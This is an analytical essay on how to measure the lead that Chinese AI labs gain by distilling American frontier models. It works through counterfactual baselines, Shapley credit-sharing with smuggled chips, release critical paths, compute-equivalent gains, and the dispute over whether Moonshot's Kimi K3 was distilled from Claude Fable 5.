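An estimate of distillation's effect should also leave out the months that labs would lose if they could no longer use American models as research tools. Anthropic counts that use together with distillation as "illicit model access".

The effect of removing distillation can depend on which labs lose Claude's outputs. Most methods of causal inference assume that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) gives contagious disease as a case where this can fail. Skipping a vaccine carries little risk for one person in a vaccinated town, but much more if the whole town skips it. The effects of distillation spread similarly, from one lab's model to the next. If lab A distils Claude and lab B distils only lab A's model, removing Claude's outputs from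 lab B alone changes nothing, because it never had any. Removing them from both labs gives lab B a worse model to distil.

The choice also depends on whether the gap is a lab's or a country's. A country's gap is that of its best model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performed comparably to DeepSeek's V4 on most public benchmarks. With rivals that close, one lab could lose several months without changing China's gap much, because another lab's model would then be the country's best.

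**From what date.** When Lewis imagined an event away, he held the past fixed until just before it. By that rule, a lab that loses access to frontier outputs on 1 January 2026 keeps whatever it learned in 2025, including any model already trained on them. Removing the outputs from 2023 onwards is a far bigger change, because the gains compound. CNAS describes a cycle in which a lab feeds capabilities gained in post-training back into the next round of pre-training, so each generation starts from a higher base.

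The claim also has to specify when the effect is measured. In an example from Hernán and Robins, antibiotics for plague cut deaths by 95% over one year but have no effect over a hundred years, since everyone dies either way. Similarly, losing access might set a lab back four months at its next release but hardly at all three releases later, if the lab used the time to build its own data operation. Or the delay might grow with each release.

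**The follower's plans** may be held fixed or allowed to change. If they can change, a lab without frontier outputs could pay experts to write solutions, use another teacher model, or generate more attempts with its own model. CNAS points out that when an American company's servers generate the training data, a Chinese lab saves its own scarce compute for other work. So a lab that made its own data would have fewer chips left for that work.

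The answer also depends on how much time the labs have to adapt. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. CNAS notes that China's industry for expert-written data is underdeveloped and takes this as a sign of dependence. If both observations are correct, a lab cut off overnight would struggle. They are weaker evidence about a world in which the outputs had never been available, because the labs would have had years, and a strong reason, to build the pipelines they skipped.

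### Three baselines

Combining the choice of who loses the outputs with the choice of whether anything replaces them gives three baselines that are worth naming.

| Baseline | Who loses the frontier outputs | What replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Removal-only | One lab | Nothing |
| One-lab | One lab | The lab's best substitute, which may be another follower's model that learned from frontier outputs |
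| All-labs | Every follower lab | The best substitute that remains, with other followers' models now weaker too |

Each baseline still needs a list of the outputs removed and a starting date. CNAS's twin training runs use the removal-only baseline, while its warning that Chinese developers can distil from one another applies to the all-labs baseline. Although both appear in the same paper, they would need separate estimates.

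For a single lab, the removal-only baseline usually gives the largest lead erased and the one-lab baseline the smallest. Being allowed to use a substitute doesn't hurt a lab unless it chooses badly, because it can decline the substitute. The all-labs baseline takes the outputs from every other follower too, which makes the substitutes weaker, but a weak substitute still tends to be better than none. The ranking can fail for a lab that was already training on other followers' models alongside Claude's answers. The all-labs baseline makes those models worse, while the removal-only baseline leaves them unchanged, so a lab that relied on them heavily could lose more under the all-labs baseline.

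### When an equally good substitute was at hand

A lab could have two collections of worked programming solutions, equal in size and quality, one written by Claude and the other by an open-weight model trained without any closed model's help. If the lab trains on Claude's collection, its new model picks up some of Claude's habits, such as the libraries it prefers and a few of its typical mistakes. Without that collection, the lab would have used the other one and released an equally capable model on the same day. Claude's outputs therefore shaped the model but didn't erase any of the lead.

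Philosophers call this preemption. In a standard example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second sees this and doesn't fire. If the first hadn't fired, the second would have killed him. Everyone agrees that the first assassin caused the death, even though the death did not depend on her.

Real substitutes are seldom as good or as prompt as the one in the invented case. They are more like Billy's rock in an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and smashes it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have smashed the bottle moments later, so only the timing depended on Suzy. Jonathan Bennett's case of a forest fire is similar. Rain in December delays a fire from January to February, and people would ordinarily call the rain a cause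 of the delay but not of the fire. In the same sense, Claude's outputs could be the reason a Chinese model appeared in July instead of September without being the reason China has such a model. Distillation would then have erased two months of the lead.

If the lab in the invented case had trained on both collections when either would have been enough, this would be symmetrical overdetermination, as when two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. Lewis distinguished such cases from preemption and thought that people have no clear judgements about them. Still, removing either collection alone would change nothing, while removing both might delay the lab by months, so two separate findings of "no effect" do not show that the collections had no effect together.

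After decades of trouble with preemption, Lewis replaced dependence with influence in his last theory, published in 2000. Roughly, c influences e if changes in whether, when and how c happens would change whether, when and how e happens. Changing Claude's answers would have changed the student model somewhat, while changing the unused collection would not have affected it. By this standard, Claude's outputs are among the causes of the student model, however large the erased lead was.

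"Distillation contributed to this model" and "distillation made the difference to the gap" need different evidence. Server logs, or a student that repeats its teacher's peculiar mistakes, can support the first claim. The second also requires evidence about what else the lab could have used. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts the first and mostly rejects the second. Beren writes that synthetic data from frontier models gives a student's reasoning an efficient start, especially when it enters training early, but that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that stopping it would not hamper the labs massively. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study whether existing open-weight models "can provide the same uplift", which would help test the second claim by showing whether labs had a substitute.

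The lead erased is an estimate of how much further apart the two countries' models would be without distillation, and it does not measure guilt. A company that sends millions of prompts through false accounts and builds a product on the answers cannot excuse itself by pointing to a substitute it never used, any more than the assassin can by pointing to her partner. It used the false accounts whether the lead erased is zero months or ten. The legal case that Sokhansanj outlines also rests on how a lab got access, not on how much it gained.

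The complaint has more force when the substitute is another lab's distilled model. Suppose five Chinese labs all distil Claude, and any one of them, if cut off from Claude, could train on the other four labs' models and lose nothing. Under the one-lab baseline, distillation by each lab erased zero months of the lead. It would be wrong to conclude that distillation had no effect, since without Claude's outputs all five might be six months further back. The all-labs baseline correctly attributes those six months to distillation by all five labs together, and leaves open how to divide them among the labs.

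### Sharing the credit with chips

Distillation is also only one explanation people give for how Chinese labs have stayed close. Anthropic also cites talent and export-control loopholes. The Council on Foreign Relations describes DeepSeek V4 as dependent on American technology, citing both the accusations of distillation and the official claim that DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Dividing the effect between two such causes is a further problem, even with a fully specified baseline.

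The numbers below are invented. "Extra chips" means chips that the follower smuggled in or rented abroad, and each entry is how many months the follower trails the leader.

| | Without extra chips | With extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 12 | 7 |
| With distillation | 8 | 5 |

In the actual world, the trailing lab has both distillation and extra chips, and the gap is 5 months. If only distillation ended, the gap would grow to 7 months, so distillation narrows it by 2. If the extra chips were removed first, the gap would grow to 8 months, and ending distillation after that would widen it to 12, so distillation narrows it by 4. The estimate depends on the order of removal because distillation matters less to a lab that has plenty of chips.

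In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint gain by calculating what each contributor adds in every possible order and taking the average. Here distillation gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 months and the chips get (5 + 3) / 2 = 4. Shapley's shares always add up to the whole gain, which here is the 7 months between 12 and 5. The figures from removing one factor at a time may not. Ending distillation alone adds 2 months and removing the chips alone adds 3, a total of 5.

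The Shapley value, 3 months here, is a fair way to share out credit, but it does not predict the result of any policy. A government that stopped distillation would widen this gap by 2 months if the smuggling continued, or by 4 months if it had already stopped the smuggling.

The average also doesn't show whether distillation is worth more or less to a lab with more chips. In the table it is worth less, because distillation and chips partly replace each other, which fits CNAS's point that distillation saves the follower's compute. Anthropic's point that distillation needs a minimum amount of compute suggests the outputs would instead be worth more to a lab with more chips. In the earlier invented case, with a gap of 6 months, distillation was worth 4 months to a lab that kept its chips and 2 to a lab that lost them. This is the reverse of the table, yet the Shapley value is again 3. Both effects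 are plausible, and neither CNAS nor Anthropic estimates how large they are.

At the extreme, each input might be useless without the other. The gap would then be 5 months with both and 12 months otherwise. One person could truthfully say that distillation erased 7 months, and another that smuggling did, although the lead shrank by only 7 months in total. So even if Anthropic or the Council on Foreign Relations is right to name both causes, a reader still can't tell whether ending distillation alone would restore all of the lost lead or almost none of it.

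Anthropic also counts talent as a cause, which makes the division harder still. Three causes can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the Shapley calculation needs the gap for each, but we can observe only one. Some of the other seven make little sense. For example, a lab with chips and Claude's answers but no capable researchers would have no model, so it would have no gap to measure in months.

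## Time saved: months to the same capability

Once someone has fixed a baseline, the most literal way to count months is on the follower's own calendar. Choose a level of capability, x. Let A(x) be the date when the follower reached it, and B(x) the date when it would have reached it without frontier outputs. The time saved is

B(x) − A(x).

If a lab released a model as good as GPT-5.2 in June, and would have taken until September without distillation, the lab saved three months.

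The time saved can differ from the lead erased. Suppose the follower has a model at level F today but would have had a weaker one, at F′, without the leader's outputs. For a backward-looking gap, the lead erased is the time the leader took to get from F′ to F. The time saved is how long the follower would need to make the same progress without those outputs. The two are equal only if the follower, unaided, would progress as fast as the leader did.

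### Matching on more than one test

"The same capability" has to cover a wide range of tasks, because a model can match its teacher on the tasks its developers concentrated on and trail on others. Kimi K3, for example, scored 1,679 in a front-end code ranking where people compare the web pages that models build, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Moonshot also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with both American models, in an announcement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

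The time to catch up depends on the skill measured. Moonshot matched Fable 5 at building web pages in 37 days, but at hard mathematics it had not yet matched GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. If a match requires the follower to catch up in every subject, Kimi K3 never reached Fable 5. A broad index gives an average date, which is more useful for comparing labs but hides the differences between subjects.

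The White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that illicitly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) gives a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting security holes in ten test scenarios. The holes were not public, so Z.ai, the model's developer, could hardly have trained for them. Lebovic adds that the scenarios do not represent the model's general abilities, and that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat it. Because a distilled model can pass the original at one task while trailing it at others, there is no single date on which it "caught up", and anyone measuring time saved should choose the tests before looking at the results.

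### What a release waits for

A lab cannot release a model until it has obtained chips, run pre-training, prepared data for post-training, run reinforcement learning and tested the result. Some of these steps can overlap. Engineers can collect worked solutions during pre-training, but reinforcement learning cannot start until there is a pre-trained model. Project managers call the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence the critical path. Shortening a step brings the release forward only if the step is on this path.

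In this invented schedule, frontier outputs cut data preparation from five months to three.

| Step | Waits for | Own data (months) | Frontier outputs (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips | Nothing | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Pre-training | Chips | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Prepare post-training data | Nothing | 0–5 | 0–3 |
| Reinforcement learning | Pre-training and data | 7–10 | 7–10 |
| Testing | Reinforcement learning | 10–11 | 10–11 |

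Distillation saved two months of data work, but the release still comes at month 11 because reinforcement learning could not start until pre-training was finished.

More generally, let P be the month when pre-training ends, D the month when the lab's own data would be ready, and D′ the month when the data is ready with frontier outputs. Reinforcement learning starts at whichever is later, the pre-trained model or the data, so the time saved is

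max(P, D) − max(P, D′).

With P = 7, D = 5 and D′ = 3, the release comes no earlier. If the outputs let the lab finish its data work in month 6 instead of month 8, the release comes one month earlier. If they let it finish in month 8 instead of month 10, the release comes two months earlier. The outputs save two months of data work in all three cases.

A lab with a poor data operation has the most time to gain. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of China's leading labs in 2026, argues that these labs distil mainly to fix a shortage of good data, and that the shortage is worse at independent labs such as Moonshot than at labs inside large technology companies. If the shortage is bad enough that a finished pre-trained model would sit idle until the data is ready, distillation saves months. A lab may instead release on time with worse data. It then loses capability rather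 than time, and that loss has to be converted into months to estimate the time distillation saves.

Frontier outputs can shorten other steps too. CNAS argues that a better-prepared student succeeds more often during reinforcement learning. If that cut reinforcement learning from three months to two in the schedule above, the release would come a month earlier no matter how early the data was ready, because testing can't start until reinforcement learning ends. A lab also can't really generate its own data and pre-train in parallel if both steps need the same chips. If generating the data delayed pre-training by a month, buying a rival's outputs instead would save that month.

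Time saved on a step that doesn't bring the current release forward may still lead to an earlier next release. For example, a data team that finishes two months early can start on the next model's data.

### Turning capability points into months

Outsiders don't have a lab's schedule. What they can sometimes estimate is how much capability distillation added, in points on an index such as ECI, and they divide this by a yearly rate of progress to get months:

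months = 12 × (points added) / (points per year).

The number of months saved depends on whose rate of progress is used to convert ECI points into time. If frontier outputs added 3.5 ECI points to a Chinese model, that equals 1.7 months at the 25 points a year that scaling01 found for Anthropic, or 2.3 months at the 18.1 points a year found when Mythos Preview is left out of the data. At Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, it equals 3 months. The follower's rate should be used to calculate the time saved, and the leader's rate to calculate the lead erased. An article that uses the wrong rate can be off by nearly a factor of two, even if the 3.5-point estimate is exact.

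Even the follower's measured rate is the wrong one to use, because it already includes the effect of distillation. The time saved depends on how fast the follower would have improved without the outputs. If 3.8 of Moonshot's 13.8 points a year came from frontier outputs, Moonshot would have improved by 10 points a year without them and needed 4.2 months to gain 3.5 points. The measured rate gives 3 months. If distillation helps at all, dividing by the measured rate understates the time it saved, and the more it helps, the larger the error. Correcting the error requires knowing how much distillation contributed to the rate, which is what the calculation was supposed to find out.

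The difference also grows with the time since the baseline's starting date. At these invented rates, Moonshot would be 3.8 points short after a year without frontier outputs and 7.6 points short after two. At 10 points a year, it would need 4.6 months to make up 3.8 points and 9.1 months to make up 7.6.

But subtracting distillation's share from the measured rate may overcorrect. A follower that fell further behind would have more published methods and proven ideas to copy, so it might improve by more than 10 points a year. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

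### Kimi K3 and the 37 days

A simpler way to test an accusation of distillation is to check whether there was time for it. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said the US government had information that Moonshot developed K3 this way, and that the company had built an internal system for distilling American models on a large scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it.

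*Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports Moonshot's reply that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train a state-of-the-art model. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, gave a shorter interval. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, quotes him as joking that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. On 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce took up the argument, citing the "extremely short interval" between Chinese and American releases in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

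Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3, but the model was on general release for only about 18 of those days. Fortune (2026) reports that, days after the launch, US officials disrupted access to Fable and Mythos for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. Lawfare, a site that covers national security law, dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the return to 1 July, which leaves about three days of general release in June and 15 in July. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, also gives 18 days, but places them all after the model's return. Anthropic didn't sell Claude in China during any of them, so these are the days when distillation was possible, not evidence that it took place.

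Eighteen days, or even 37, are too few for Fable 5 to have shaped K3's pre-training, as MindStudio argues. Other dates support this. Moonshot was raising money for K3's development by January, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* (2026). Attention Residuals, a method for passing information between a network's layers and one of K3's main architectural changes, appeared in a technical report in March. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters on 21 July that K3's improvement came from such changes and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. 李 (2026) reports his remarks in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* and adds that Dean Ball, then at OpenAI and a critic of K3's release, also accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

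The interval was long enough for Moonshot to have used Fable 5 in the last stages of training. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the model, Moonshot followed pre-training with supervised fine-tuning, then trained nine specialised versions with reinforcement learning and distilled them into one model. That distillation, a routine step at AI labs, used Moonshot's own models as teachers. Fable 5's answers could have been used for fine-tuning, or Fable 5 could have graded attempts during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning needs comparatively little text. DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, while Huang, describing Moonshot's training methods, spoke of 20 trillion tokens of training data, about 3,000 times as much. A lab that already had its collection and training software running could plausibly gather and use a fine-tuning set of R1's size within weeks.

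The interval also has no bearing on distillation from earlier teachers. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 4.6 in February. That February, Anthropic also attributed to Moonshot 3.4 million exchanges covering reasoning, coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision. Moonshot was already working on K3 by then. ignacyr reports that K3 calls itself Claude 15% of the time. If that is right, K3's training data probably included text from Claude, but the text could have come from any Claude model, or from Claude's answers posted on the public web.

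The short interval between Fable 5 and K3 weakens the narrow accusation, that K3 gained months from Fable 5, because it limits how much of K3 could have depended on that model. If Moonshot had finished pre-training before 9 June, then without Fable 5 it would have had the same pre-trained model in July, and would have lacked only what a few weeks of late training on Fable's outputs added. That might be a fraction of a month or, in a subject such as web design where Fable was unusually strong, a good deal more. The 37-day interval doesn't address the wider claim that K3 gained months from Claude models in general, and nobody on Moonshot's side has answered that claim with dates.

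### Models that followers could not query

If frontier outputs save followers time, followers should take longer to match a withheld model than one they can query. Interconnected predicted that delayed or limited American releases would be only "a temporary setback" for the labs that rely on distillation, with independent labs suffering most. It reports that many people instead expected such releases to end large-scale distillation by China.

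Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026 and never put it on general sale. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was still six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The clearest figures since then come from Anthropic's own security researchers, who in September tested several models on 100 randomly chosen tasks that involve exploiting flaws in compiled software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and the earlier GLM-5.2 never did (quoted in Willison, 2026). So a Chinese model came close to Mythos Preview on this test in under six months. Z.ai, which made it, is one of the independent labs that Interconnected expected to suffer most.

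Followers took similar amounts of time to match several models that anyone could query. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, notes that Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, 54 to 53, two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

| Leader's model | Who could query it | Follower | Basis of comparison | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any customer | Kimi K2.6 | Artificial Analysis index | 2 months |
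| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any customer | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks (CAISI, AISI) | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Any customer | Open-weight models | Cloutier and colleagues | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Any customer | Open-weight models | Cloutier and colleagues | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | GLM-5.3, close but not equal | Anthropic's exploit tasks | Under 6 months |

The comparison is weak evidence that withholding Mythos Preview delayed followers little or not at all. The wait of about six months is within the usual lag, which AISI puts at 4 to 7 months. But if Anthropic ran each task once, the result is four successes against six, a difference that chance could easily produce, and a full match on other tasks may take much longer. On ECI, Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos Preview in July.

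By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a later public model, on the general Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used. If Fable 5.1 is at least as strong as Mythos Preview on that index, a Chinese lab caught up with Mythos Preview in seven months or less. Seven months is longer than most of the waits in the table, but not by enough to attribute the difference to withholding.

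Mythos Preview was also only partly out of reach. From 9 June followers could query Fable 5, probably a distilled version of Mythos Preview, so they had no public access to a related model for only about nine weeks. Fable 5 was a limited source of cyber skills, since its safeguards often passed suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3's progress on exploits therefore suggests that a follower can get a long way in a subject with little direct teaching. Z.ai may equally have relied on general coding skill, some of it learned from other American models.

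However, differences in model size and compute may also explain part of a delay. Labs tend to hold back their largest models, and scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. A follower that took a year to match such a model might be short of chips, so blaming the whole delay on missing outputs would overrate distillation. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Anthropic's staff already had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the wait for GLM-5.3 was about seven months from then. But the in-house period of most other models is unknown, so announcement dates give the fairer comparison.

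Anthropic and OpenAI also withhold some subjects in the models they release, using safety filters that block many requests about cyberattacks and biological weapons. scaling01 reasons that a follower relying on distillation should therefore be unusually weak in those subjects. Kimi K3 fits this prediction. It came first in front-end code but never gained full control of a target in the joint British and American tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason. GLM-5.2 does not fit, because CAISI found it about six months behind overall but only four behind on cyber. In Lebovic's tests, GLM 5.1 was also better at hacking than its alleged teacher. Training aimed at public coding benchmarks would also make a model look better at coding than at cyber, even without distillation.

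A stronger experiment would compare the same follower with two American models of similar size, one on general sale and one withheld, using the same tests. Anthropic's exploit tasks cannot be used for this because Opus 4.6, the public model in that comparison, scored zero, so followers had no score above zero to match.

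## Compute saved

A trailing lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs may also need less compute to reach a given capability. Researchers express this saving as a multiple, meaning how many times as much compute the lab would have needed without those outputs.

### Reading the saving off a curve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. They defined it for any improvement that developers add after pre-training, and calculated it by comparing two models trained with the same compute, C. The model without the improvement scores p, and the model with it scores p\*. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the improvement would need to score p\*.

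Estimating C′ requires a scaling curve, which plots score against training compute for models built to the same recipe. Over a limited range, the score often rises by about the same amount each time compute doubles:

score = k ln(C) + b.

Here k is the steepness of the line, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. If distillation adds Δ to the score, an undistilled model needs e^(Δ/k) times the compute to reach the same score. In one of the 2023 paper's cases, 200 times the compute raised a mathematics score by 20 percentage points, while a better way of choosing among candidate answers raised it by 8. Getting the same 8 points from compute alone would therefore take 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

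When extra compute barely raises a score, a small improvement in the score translates into an enormous estimated gain in compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers was equivalent to multiplying compute by 5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 1,700 on MATH, a harder set. They thought some of their estimates were implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line assumption.

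The gain can also change with the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. The gain from distillation probably tends to shrink as runs grow, because a student close to its teacher's level has less left to learn. But a student can surpass its teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, and Lambert, in Interconnects, attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus.

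Researchers have to measure the gain from distillation on benchmarks, even though pre-training loss, the error a model makes when predicting text, follows compute more smoothly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a rival's answers would not affect it either, since that also happens after pre-training.

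The compute-equivalent gain is calculated by removing a rival's outputs and letting the lab make up for them only by pre-training more. A real lab could also find other data, so C′/C is closer to an upper limit on the compute those outputs saved than to an estimate of it.

### What the evidence shows

Davidson and colleagues made an early estimate of the gain from distillation using Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, and ChatGPT had taken about 10 times as much compute to train, so they estimated that distillation was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used only 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original training. But OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute, and the factor of 10 was the central value in a guessed range of 4 to 24. The two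 models also had different designs and training data.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) collects more recent evidence. Its main case is DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into Qwen2.5, a family of smaller open-weight models. On MATH, the distilled models matched undistilled ones that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the saving was only several-fold.

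The same students also show how much capability a small model loses. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
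| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters. It kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The MATH result alone would overstate how much of R1's ability the student kept.

Some of the gain may also come from reasoning training in general rather than from the teacher. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding that, on at least some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Qwen students learned to reason at length by imitating R1. If the undistilled models on the scaling curve had no reasoning training, the comparison credits R1 with the effect of a technique that the students' developer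 could have applied without it.

The case also differs somewhat from the one the accusers have in mind. Epoch AI says the students had access to R1's full probabilities, although the dataset it describes consists of 800,000 written examples, about 4 billion tokens. A rival could collect that kind of text from a closed model, but usually without the model's full reasoning, which American companies now tend to hide. DeepSeek's engineers could read all of R1's reasoning.

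Epoch AI then looked for savings that hold across many tests. Olmo 3, the open model from Lambert's institute, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 used about a sixth of the compute. Because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's pipeline, Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. The bound applies only to Olmo 3, and another lab might gain more from a stronger teacher.

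OpenAI's "mini" models are the other broad case. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do considerably worse on other benchmarks, especially tests of factual recall. OpenAI can use its teachers' weights and probabilities, so its results probably overstate what an outsider could achieve.

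Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab come close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so if that guess is right, distillation makes up for a good part of their disadvantage but not all of it. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and as of late November it listed no newer publications on distillation. No lab has published the paired training runs that CNAS described.

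### Final runs, experiments and borrowed chips

Even an exact compute-equivalent gain would apply only to the final training run, which produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of a lab's budget goes to such runs. They used documents that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) published before selling shares in Hong Kong, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

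| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. These figures measure spending, not operations. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

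Suppose frontier outputs make final runs g times cheaper, and final runs take a share s of the budget. Without the outputs, the lab would need

1 + s(g − 1)

times its actual budget to build the same models. With a threefold gain, that comes to 1.25 times for Z.ai and 1.45 times for MiniMax. "Distillation cut the compute threefold" could therefore be true of Z.ai's final runs, although the company had saved only a fifth of the total compute it would otherwise have needed.

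Savings on experiments could matter more. If frontier outputs had halved the rest of Z.ai's research compute, perhaps by supplying data it would otherwise have had to generate, then without those outputs Z.ai would have needed 1.88 times its budget.

Denain and Wu looked for indirect signs of such a saving. A follower that can learn from the leader should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic attributed more exchanges to MiniMax than to DeepSeek or Moonshot. But about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute went to a video model, Hailuo 02. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, though that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and wide error margins, the comparison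 is weak evidence either way.

The leader also spends compute when it answers the follower's questions. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and his own institute took a similar shortcut when it made synthetic data for Olmo 3. It did not own enough chips, so it used millions of GPU hours on a government supercomputer and Microsoft's cloud. A Chinese lab that has money but cannot buy more chips has an even stronger reason to use someone else's compute. It can pay by the query, which Lambert considers much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs and setting them up.

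The borrowed compute can be tiny. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so R1 needed about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to write the 4 billion tokens for its Qwen students. That is less than 0.01% of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. Labs that generate far more text than they keep can borrow much more. A million hours on H800 GPUs, which were made for the Chinese market, comes to between 2 and 7 × 10²³ operations at 5 to 20% of peak speed, or 4 to 18% of R1's training compute. Neither figure measures how much the student gains, since the value of the teacher's answers comes mainly from the training its developer has already done.

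### Why the student still has to practise

The teacher's compute is of limited use in reinforcement learning because, as Lambert argues, the student has to make its own attempts, which the follower must run on its own chips. The training can correct only the mistakes the student makes itself. A teacher's solution may contain a step that the student would take once in a million attempts. Imitating that solution can be useful, but it does not show the student where its own reasoning goes wrong.

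The formula for a lab's budget also works within a single run. Suppose half of a run's compute goes to work that would take three times as much compute without frontier outputs, and the other half goes to the student's attempts, which the outputs don't reduce. Without the outputs, the run would need 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 times the compute. If the attempts take four fifths of the run, the factor is only 1.4. Leading labs have been moving toward runs in which attempts take a larger share. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

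Longer tasks limit the saving further. CNAS expects using an American model as a grader to have a very different effect on a problem that takes 10,000 tokens to solve than on one that takes 10 million. The grade might be equally short in both cases, but the student model has to write a thousand times as much for the longer problem.

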